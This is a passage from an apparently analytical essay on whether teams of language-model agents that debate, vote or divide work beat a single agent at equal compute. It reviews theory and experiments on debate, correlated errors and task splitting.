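The analysis also compares agents that communicate with agents that only vote. The task is to decide whether a string of *N* bits contains an odd number of ones, and each agent can write only about log *N* steps. A team that combines results in pairs needs *N* agents, while a vote without communication needs a number of agents that grows faster than any polynomial in *N*. Communication has this advantage only when each agent is limited to few steps, because a single agent that can write *N* steps can solve the problem alone.

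The researchers then tried the methods on two Llama models from 2024. In the task of finding one sentence in a long document, a vote among agents that each read everything became less accurate as the document grew, while the accuracy of a team that divided the document held steady. On the odd-or-even task, combining in pairs was the most accurate method, especially on longer strings. On chains of facts, the team was usually more accurate than the vote, and the difference increased with the length of the chain. With only four links, the vote was sometimes more accurate, possibly because the team could make a mistake in every round. Current models handle long texts much better, so the gaps may have narrowed.

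In all these experiments, the researchers programmed how the work was divided, so the models only had to do the parts. In current coding tools, the main agent has to choose how to divide the work and then combine the results. The combining step was missing in the Kimi Code run.

### What a fragment leaves out

A common objection to factored cognition is that some insights require one person or model to consider the whole problem. The best evidence for this objection comes from an experiment with people. The research nonprofit Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review and make a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step, such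 as one smaller claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the combined estimate for any step fell below a cut-off, the whole claim counted as false.

Ought analysed 49 of these arguments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the most favourable settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and accuracy fell to 55% under another plausible choice. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

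The failures are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. Details scattered through the review made clear that they were older, and one had finished college, but no short quotation could convey this. In another review, a reader could tell that the critic liked the film from a paragraph that sympathetically described a woman's series of small humiliations, but no single sentence expressed this.

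Ought hoped that larger trees would capture such evidence. It gave its judges fragments on purpose, but a language-model team also has the simpler option of letting every agent read the entire review and dividing only the work. The objection still applies when the material is too long for one context window, or long enough to make an agent unreliable.

Ought's experiment tested only half of factored cognition, because the experts who built the arguments had read the whole review. Splitting a problem can be as hard as solving it. The street-lamp problem was easy to split because everyone knows how to calculate a payback time, but in research, finding the right intermediate statement is often the discovery itself. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow compares using language models on P versus NP to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon, with "just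 too much to do on the way". But a week earlier, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), his fellow complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had considered much the same AI proofs and expected a proof of P ≠ NP before long.

Defenders of splitting can reply that the first split needn't be right. Agents can try many splits and drop those whose parts fail, as long as a checker can detect the failures. But they can't split blindly, because the number of cases can grow too large. In Fortnow's example, the task is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Agents could split it by asking whether a particular user belongs to the group, then asking the same about the next user in each case. Each question is simple, but after 60 of them there could be a billion billion cases, and sharing them among agents doesn't reduce the total.

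Parts can also depend on one another. Suppose two agents repair the settings window from the debugging example, where the page sends `theme` and the server expects `colour_theme`. One changes the page to match the server, while the other changes the server to match the page. Either repair would have worked alone, but together they leave the page sending `colour_theme` and the server expecting `theme`. The usual solution is to agree on whatever the parts share before anyone starts, and to record which parts depend on which, as the dependency graph used for Fermat's Last Theorem does. This prevents many conflicts, but it can't shorten a task in which every step depends on the one before, which may be why teams tend to do worse than single agents on sequential planning.

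### A test for whether a task splits

These results suggest a way to test on paper whether a task splits well. The first step is to list the parts of the task and draw an arrow from each part to every part that needs its result. If *W* is the total work in all the parts and *D* is the work along the longest path of arrows, any number of agents can finish at most *W*/*D* times as fast as one agent. The second step is to write the instructions for each part and the message that each arrow would carry. The task splits badly if a capable stranger couldn't do a part from its instructions and messages alone, or if the messages are nearly as long as the work.

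Checking many contracts for one kind of clause splits about as well as any task can. Suppose a company wants to know which of its 600 supply contracts let the supplier raise prices without notice. Reading one contract takes ten minutes, and so does compiling the final list. *W* is then 6,010 minutes and *D* is 20, so a large enough team could finish about 300 times sooner. The instructions fit in a paragraph, and each message is just a contract number and a quoted clause.

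Suppose a novelist wants to change the murderer in a finished detective story of 30 chapters. A clue in chapter 4 and the confession in chapter 28 each depend on the other, so no chapter can safely be rewritten first. The instructions for chapter 12 would have to cover who knows what by then, which clues readers have seen and how the ending will explain them, which is most of the plot. The novelist could first work out the new plot and list every passage that has to change, and the chapters would then become separate jobs, but working out the plot is the hard part and requires knowing the whole book.

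## What agents can gain by reading one another's reasoning

Agents can check 600 contracts with almost no discussion, because each can read its share alone. The second premise concerns harder cases, in which an agent does better by reading another's reasoning. How much it can gain depends first on whether the other agent has seen anything that it hasn't.

### Agents with the same prompt

Suppose five copies of a model receive only the complaint that a settings window doesn't save. However long they discuss it, they won't learn that the server expects a field called `colour_theme`, because none of them has seen the server's log.

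The general rule behind this is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: processing some data can't increase what the data reveal about something else. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question, *C* everything in an agent's context, and *M* the messages that a team writes on the basis of *C*. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how much knowing *C* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*. Since the messages can depend on the answer only through the context,

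*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*).

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* applies this to a team whose final answer depends only on messages. One agent with the full context could write the same messages and then apply the team's rule for turning them into an answer. It would be right exactly as often as the team, so its lowest achievable error rate can't be higher than the team's.

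Debaters usually keep the prompt and read the messages as well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a matching result for them. Let *X* be the shared prompt, *X*₁ to *X*ₖ the evidence that only one agent sees, and *H* the transcript of the whole discussion. Then

if *I*(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ | *X*) = 0, also *I*(*Y*; *H* | *X*) = 0.

The vertical bar means "given *X*". If the private evidence adds no information about the answer beyond what the prompt contains, neither does the transcript, because the agents produced it from only the prompt, that evidence and chance. A perfect reasoner could then answer just as well without the transcript.

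### Reasoners with limited time

Language models are not perfect reasoners, so an agent can benefit from a message that adds no information in the theorem's sense. For example, the number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, so the message "83 × 97" adds no information. But an agent that hasn't found the factors can use the message, and can confirm it with one multiplication.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states this limit explicitly. A real model can get more accurate by computing longer on the same prompt, whether by talking with other agents, drawing more samples, or writing a longer chain of reasoning. The theorem doesn't rank these methods, so only experiments can refute the equal-budget claim.

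Reading other agents' chains of thought can also let an agent find the right answer when none of them has reached it, which voting on their answers cannot do. Suppose two agents calculate the yearly saving from the town's 2,000 LED street lamps, where the right answer is €144,000. One subtracts 60 watts from 150, gets 80 and arrives at €128,000. The other subtracts correctly but misplaces the decimal point in the electricity price and arrives at €14,400. An agent that reads both calculations can see that they differ in two places, recheck those and get €144,000. If it had received only the two answers, it would have known that at least one was wrong but not which steps to recheck.

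The theorem also assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* models an agent that uses its context poorly as one working from a damaged copy. Messages from other agents can't contain more information about the answer than the full context does, but they can contain more than the damaged copy. For example, if one agent overlooks a fact in a very long conversation, a helper that read only a short extract may report that fact more reliably.

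### When a debate helps and when it hurts

Suppose a fraction *p* of a group's answers are right before a round of debate. Each wrong agent turns right with probability *a*, and each right agent turns wrong with probability *b*. After the round, the expected fraction of right answers is

*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*.

Gains and losses balance at *q* = *a* / (*a* + *b*). Rearranging gives *p*′ − *q* = (1 − *a* − *b*)(*p* − *q*), so accuracy moves towards *q* from either side without overshooting, as long as *a* + *b* is no more than 1.

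With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the threshold *q* is 0.75. A group at 0.60 gains 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and loses 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so it rises to 0.66. A group at 0.90 gains 0.03 and loses 0.09, so it falls to 0.84. In both groups, a wrong agent is three times as likely to change its mind as a right one. But the stronger group has nine right agents for every wrong one, so more of its agents switch from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

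Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives this threshold by assuming that *a* and *b* stay the same however many agents are right. Real agents probably change their answers more often when more of the others disagree with them. If *a* is proportional to the share of right agents and *b* to the share of wrong ones, so that *a* = *sp* and *b* = *s*(1 − *p*), the gain and the loss both equal *sp*(1 − *p*), and debate doesn't change the share of right agents on average. If large majorities are persuasive out of proportion to their size, debate enlarges whichever side starts ahead.

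Changed answers in a transcript don't prove that the agents persuaded one another. Suppose an agent ignores the others and answers again, with a 60% chance of being right each time. On average, it will correct 60% of its wrong answers and abandon 40% of its right ones, which puts the threshold at 0.6, its own accuracy. To measure influence, researchers need a control group of agents that answer again without reading anything.

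### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that under certain assumptions debate leaves each agent's expected chance of being right exactly where it was. An agent's belief in their model works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent draws a ball to choose its answer. After reading the group's answers, it adds one ball for each of them. (Formally, the belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule.)

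An agent with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one is right 60% of the time. Suppose it reads five answers, including its own, from agents with the same belief, and adds a ball for each. It can expect three right answers and two wrong ones, which would leave it with nine balls out of 15 for the right answer, still 60%. If all five answers happen to be right, its chance rises to 11 in 15. If only one is right, it falls to 7 in 15. Averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, its chance stays at 60%. This makes it a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value.

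The proof requires that an agent's belief in the right answer equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which is the case when they all start alike. The agents in the model also count answers and ignore the arguments for them, so a right answer with a sound proof moves them no more than a wrong answer with a bad one. The second premise depends on agents being able to recognise good reasoning. The theorem assumes they can't and shows what follows, so it isn't evidence about whether they can.

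The experiments bear on that more directly, because the models could respond to one another however they liked. In the averages given earlier, these debates beat a single run but lost to a vote over the same agents' first answers. The agents' average individual accuracy stayed about the same from round to round. On arithmetic problems with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a vote over the first answers was right 99% of the time, a two-round debate 76% and a five-round debate 67%. Debate did slightly better than the vote on some other sets, such as medical exam questions, where it scored 80.5% against the vote's 79.4%. The models in the main comparison had only seven or eight billion parameters, and today's models may be much better at telling a good argument from a bad one.

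A debate can make a team less accurate even when its members stay as accurate as before. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. Suppose they then copy one another at random until they all agree. Each agent is still right 70% of the time, but the majority's accuracy has fallen to 70% as well. Such copying can't explain the whole arithmetic result, though, because the debates ended below the 81% accuracy of a single run.

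### Three routes to a real gain

According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can raise accuracy in at least three cases: when the agents hold different evidence, when an outside checker filters their changes, and when different models make different mistakes.

Agents that hold different evidence sometimes cannot solve a problem without communicating. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit and must decide whether the number of ones is odd. An agent that knows only one or two of the bits has a fifty-fifty chance of being right, however long it thinks, but an agent that knows all three can work out the answer. The settings repair is a practical example, since one helper had seen which field the page sent and another had seen which field the server expected.

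The agents must also pass on what they have seen. If an answer depends on ten private facts and each has an independent 63% chance of being mentioned, all ten will be mentioned less than 1% of the time. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with ten such facts, all of them were mentioned in 6% of cases. In a smaller test of 50 cases, a DeepSeek reasoning model kept 94% of its writing in its private chain of thought. It always found the right answer when it had all the evidence itself, but never when the evidence was split between agents. This second test is some of the clearest evidence that what agents pass on matters, though it comes from one fairly small model on an artificial task.

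A checker helps by blocking changes from right answers to wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 90% of changes to a right answer and 10% of changes to a wrong one. In the earlier example, *a* falls from 0.3 to 0.27 and *b* from 0.1 to 0.01, so the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.96. The group at 0.90 now improves to 0.918 instead of falling to 0.84. Debate would still help that group if the checker let through almost 30% of the bad changes. Checkers this good are common in some kinds of work. In the settings case, an agent can check the result just by clicking Save and reloading the page.

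Choi and colleagues tested debate with an idealised checker, under which any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. With Qwen2.5-7B and five rounds, average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a simple vote. Nobody has such a checker for ordinary questions, so they also tried letting agents keep their answers when they agreed with the previous round's majority. That version reached 75.2%, better than ordinary debate but still below the vote. The idealised comparison also favours debate, because the vote had no checker. With a perfect checker, independent attempts succeed whenever any of them is right. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore recommends giving both methods the same checker.

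If three models each get two out of three questions right and each misses a different question, a majority vote gets all three right. If they all miss the same question, the vote misses it too. In *Diversity of Thought Elicits Stronger Reasoning Capabilities in Multi-Agent Debate Frameworks*, Hegazy (2024) reported that three different models debating school mathematics problems reached 91%, while three copies of Gemini-Pro reached 82%. But mixing models can help even if agents learn nothing from one another's reasoning. A plain vote among the three different models would also have benefited from their differences, so these figures don't show what the debate added.

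### Counting the effective voters

Agents that make the same mistakes are worth fewer votes than their number suggests. Suppose each of *n* votes has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*. The same number of independent votes would have variance σ² / *n*, so the group is as steady as

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent voters. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5 / 3 = 1.67. As *n* grows, the number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. In the example given by *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 count as about ten.

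This number measures how much the vote share fluctuates, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* also contains a theorem about committees whose members share an influence, such as the same misleading question. As such a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

Suppose several agents vote on yes-or-no questions. Each agent has a 90% chance of being right on 80% of the questions, but only a 30% chance on the other 20%, which contain a trap. A single agent is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right about 82.6% of the time. A vote of a million is right only 80% of the time, because it gets every ordinary question right and every trap question wrong. Beyond a certain size, adding voters lowers accuracy, since a small group sometimes gets a trap question right by luck.

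### How alike different models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models in a set of 71 both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that trend has continued, better models will make a mixed team more accurate but reduce the benefit of using different models.

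Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not have raised this above about 2.6. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was also equivalent to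 about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Correlation can be higher still when the voters read the same data. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three language-model trading signals had a correlation of 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. If three independent voters are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For these signals, that would have been 64.9%, but their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one signal alone.

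A vote can also fail when one of the models has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and the majority vote on 84.3%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the 98.4% will be lucky guesses, since 15 models were answering multiple-choice questions. Even so, the gap leaves room for a method that can recognise the right answer when only a minority of models give it, and reading one another's reasoning is supposed to help agents do this.

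Choosing among models' answers cannot help when all the answers are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a large comparison missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A vote among these models, or a debate that ends on one of their original answers, can therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the problems. Debaters can exceed this limit only by reaching an answer that none of them gave at first, as in the street-lamp calculation.

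Estimates based on the correlations between pairs of models put the share of such problems at only about 2%. But pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three are wrong on a quarter of the questions if the number of wrong models is always odd, but on none if it is always even.

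Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. If both rates are 20% and the correlation is 0.36, the models share 9.8% of the errors they could make. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 brings this down to 8.2%, while halving both error rates brings it down to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts of 15 open models from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families did lower the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations they rose slightly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi likewise found that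 mixing two small models made their errors less alike but improved the vote by only 0.3 percentage points, well within the noise.

Team designers may do better by measuring the models than by judging them by who made them. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 models to choose how many approvals a committee should require. The best number depended on how the members' errors overlapped and on whether a false approval was worse than a false rejection.

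In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead looked for committee members that fail differently. They had 38 models answer open-ended prompts and measured how much more a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately. Pairs whose writing had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, although the relationship was modest. Differences in the meaning of their answers showed no such relationship once the researchers controlled for structure. Committees of five chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable committees. The chosen committees gave only slightly more right answers, because on many questions where they avoided a mistake, no answer won a majority.

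## Many agents against one at equal computing cost

In 2023 and 2024, several papers reported that groups of language models beat single ones at reasoning and coding, and many of these papers used debate. In a related method, mixture-of-agents, several models answer separately and another model combines their answers into one. But as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, papers that introduced a new form of debate often compared it only with one model answering once, so the extra samples alone may explain the gains.

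### What a debate costs

By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, five agents that debate for three rounds, with answers taking up half the tokens of each sample, cost as much as

15 + 2 × 5 × 4 × ½ = 35 samples.

The first 15 are the agents' own calls, and the other 20 cover reading one another's messages. This assumes that agents read only the previous round. If every call repeats the whole discussion so far, the total rises to *KT* + ½*K*²*T*(*T* − 1)*r*, or 52.5 samples. With six rounds it would be 217.5, compared with 80 for agents that read only the previous round. Shorter answers reduce the total. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own debates, also with five agents and three rounds, each used as much compute as about 22 samples.

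Few experiments match the amount of computation exactly, but unequal comparisons can still be informative. If a single agent does as well as a team and uses no more computation, the team has no advantage at that level of computation. A comparison shows an advantage for the team only if the single agent or the independent samples use at least as much computation as the team and still do worse.

### Equal limits on thinking

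Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford ran one of the most direct tests in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They set the same limit on thinking tokens, those used for intermediate reasoning rather than prompts or final answers, for one agent and for several kinds of team. Each question required linking several facts about the world, four in the harder set.

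The team most like a single agent was a chain of helpers, in which a planner split the question into ordered steps, each helper got an equal share of the budget and passed its result on, and a last agent wrote the answer. Tran and Kiela also tried a debate between two agents, a group with roles such as fact extractor and sceptic, and independent agents with a judge who picked the best answer. A fifth design, in which helpers worked on subtasks in parallel, never had the best score. The table gives the average percentage of right answers over two question sets and four models (one Qwen, one DeepSeek and two from Google's Gemini 2.5 family).

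| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Chain of helpers | Debate | Agents with roles | Independent agents and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.7 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

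Teams win easily at the smallest budget, 100 tokens, but this is weak evidence about reasoning because neither a single agent nor a team produces a useful chain of thought with so few tokens. The limit also doesn't count tokens in final answers, so helpers can probably do some of their thinking in the messages they pass on. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the chain of helpers got 65.4% of the easier questions right at 100 tokens and 69.1% at 10,000, which suggests that the 100-token limit hardly restricted it.

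The teams had an advantage at larger budgets too, because reading messages didn't count towards the token limit. The Gemini models also tended to stop thinking well before the limit. On the harder questions, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrote fewer than 300 on average, and the chain of helpers wrote about twice as many. The chain still got only 28.7% of the questions right, against 33.1% for the single agent.

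The two methods often failed on different questions. Of 1,175 harder questions, the single agent alone was right on 124 and the chain alone on 72. On those 72, the chain had considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. On the 124 it missed, it had often drifted from the question. In 23 of those cases, the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer.

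One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, where debate beat the ordinary single agent at every limit from 500 tokens up, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000. Most of this lead disappeared when Tran and Kiela told the single agent to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering, which raised its score to 45.5%.

The chain of helpers also did better than the single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, but worse when they replaced 30%. The result at 70% fits the theoretical argument that a team can outperform a single agent that makes poor use of its context. The single agent did better when the clutter consisted of irrelevant sentences, which is more realistic. The study covers only text questions, and the agents had no tools and nothing to test their work against.

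### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested tool-using agents, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. (This is not the group that measured correlated errors.) It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first kind of team, three agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs without a vote. In the second, three agents debated. In the third, an orchestrator directed three helpers. The fourth was the same as the third, except that the helpers could also talk to one another.

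The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. The current version, published in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), adds two sets of coding and command-line tasks, bringing the total to 260 combinations. On the original four task sets, communication overhead clearly hurt performance more when agents had many tools to manage, but across all six the effect is too small to distinguish from chance.

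The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed.

| Task set | One agent | Orchestrator with helpers | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Web research | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Office work | 63 | 62 | 56 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 17 |
| Repairing software | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 28 | 35 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among several agents. For a question about a merger, one agent can follow the regulatory news, another can read company filings and a third can assess the effect on operations. A single agent worked through such sources one after another and covered less. The orchestrated team scored 80.8% higher than the single agent.

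In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six pieces of diorite into a grid and crafts the wall. The orchestrator assigned the recipe to one helper, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was needed. Every kind of team did between 39% and 70% worse than the single agent on these tasks. Debate was the best arrangement for web research and office work, but it improved on the single agent by only 9% and 6% respectively. Averaged over all task sets and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent.

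The budgets were probably not equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that the orchestrated team took 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agent, and completed less than a third as many tasks per thousand tokens. Since the two had almost the same overall success rate, the team must have used about three times as many tokens. That makes the losses on planning stronger evidence against teams, but the gain on financial analysis is weaker evidence for them, because a single agent with three times the tokens might have read more of the filings.

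The paper's error amplification figures, 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 for an orchestrated team, estimate the extra work due to failures between agents. They are easy to misread as the increase in wrong answers. Separate agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of 1.2.

The study's main conclusion is that more agents stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. This number comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

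0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on the two added benchmarks, although the final regression also includes those results. The journal version calls the threshold a "practical selection rule" and not a universal principle.

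Even that may overstate the evidence. The first coefficient is not distinguishable from zero, so the data don't fix the threshold precisely. The second, which measures whether teams help less when single agents do well, loses statistical significance once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same task set. Some of the averages are also counterexamples. Single agents scored well under 45% on command-line tasks, but an orchestrator made results worse. Debate helped slightly on office work, even though single agents scored well over 45% there.

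A later test on web research fits the general idea better. A single GPT-5.2 agent scored 45%, and the best team built on that model scored 48%. The two models with weaker single agents gained more from teams, with Gemini 3.0 Pro rising from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies, including these two. Eight of them compared teams with repeated sampling or with a baseline under a shared budget. Across these 474 comparisons, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average, and they tied or scored lower in 74% of cases. Teams also scored lower on average within each of the eight studies. The ninth study, which plotted accuracy against cost without matching the two question by question, favoured teams by 2 points.

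The teams' deficit depends on the baseline. It was 5.1 points against repeated sampling, but only 1.2 in the 114 comparisons with a shared budget. All 114 come from Tran and Kiela or from Kim and colleagues, so they add nothing to the evidence above. The sample is also hand-picked. Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, and one of them supplies 180 of the 516 team configurations. Even so, the predicted range for a new study includes a modest advantage for teams. The audit is good evidence that many reported gains depended on a weak baseline, but it doesn't show how often teams lose in general.

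Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. On 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, five agents debating for three rounds got 56.7% right and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent samples got 58.1% right with 13,982 tokens. The margin of error rules out a large advantage for debate but not one of two or three percentage points. Mixture-of-agents did clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below voting with the same amount of computation.

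To test whether the content of the messages mattered, a control condition replaced each message with one that an agent had written about a different question, cut or repeated to the same length. Accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 55.0%, so the agents apparently gained little from one another's arguments. They did persuade one another, though, since debate ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

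The experiment also included a task in which agents needed to talk. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. Every agent saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria, which favoured the right one.

| Method | Right answers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees all the criteria | 92.5% | 777 |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
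| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Vote over 30 answers from split evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Debate beat a vote by 17 points using nearly the same amount of computing, which formally supports the equal-budget claim, but random guessing would have scored 25%. In the first round, 79% of answers named the wrong candidate. When all four other agents agreed on that candidate, an agent changed its answer only 4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages were irrelevant. A larger vote makes the result worse, as it does on trap questions, because most voters start out wrong.

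Current models may share and weigh evidence much better than Llama 3.1 8B, but the comparison with the first row doesn't depend on how well they do it. If the evidence fits comfortably in one context window, splitting it among several agents creates a problem that a single agent wouldn't have.

### Long tasks with a checker

Two studies from autumn 2026 found large advantages for teams. Both gave agents long tasks and let them test their work any number of times. The agents worked as equals and posted their results where the others could read them.

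Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, used 25 small video games from the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules, the controls and the goal. Five independent Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents finished a game in 2.2% of cases, counting a success if any one of them did. Teams of five finished 8.0%. The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens, but that doesn't explain the gap, because it took 33 independent agents and 4.9 times the team's tokens to match them. For teams of three, the figures were 13 agents and 3.8 times the tokens. (These counts leave out the tokens that agents read.)

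The advantage came from a few games. No single agent finished the game LP85 in 64 attempts, while teams of five finished it 65% of the time. On seven of the 25 games, teams made slightly less progress than independent agents. Most of the other games were too hard for Sonnet 4.6 in any arrangement, although newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on the benchmark.

Park and colleagues also tested agents on packing irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. They gave 60 single agents and 20 teams of three the same three hours, so both groups had 180 agent-hours. The best single agent scored 0.883, the best team scored 0.945, and the previous record was 0.894. According to the team's log, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most filled squares, but its own program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first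 one's message, without looking at its code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece. The third agent then changed the method to count the walls of the box as filled squares.

This is some of the best evidence for the second premise. One agent read an idea that another had come up with but hadn't managed to use, and got further with it than either had before. The strongest single agent explored the same idea and did less well. The agents also benefited from a scorer that showed within minutes whether a change was an improvement. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where such feedback is less reliable, teams of two did no better than two independent attempts.

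*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways to use 100 agents for 12 hours each. The 12 tasks included speeding up programs for graphics chips and writing proofs that a computer can check. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the best of ten separate teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On a theorem-formalising task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best independent agent scored 19.0. Wang and colleagues matched agent-hours rather than tokens, but agent-hours do include the time a team spends reading and writing messages.

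They explain the result with a simple model. If the scores of independent runs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* runs is

μ + *a*ₙσ,

where *a*ₙ is about 1.54 for ten runs and 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying points in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best of 100 agents is therefore 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7, and the expected best of ten teams is 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1. Working together raises the average by more than the team loses through having fewer attempts. The model predicted which method would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It did badly where scores were far from a bell curve, for example because many runs failed completely.

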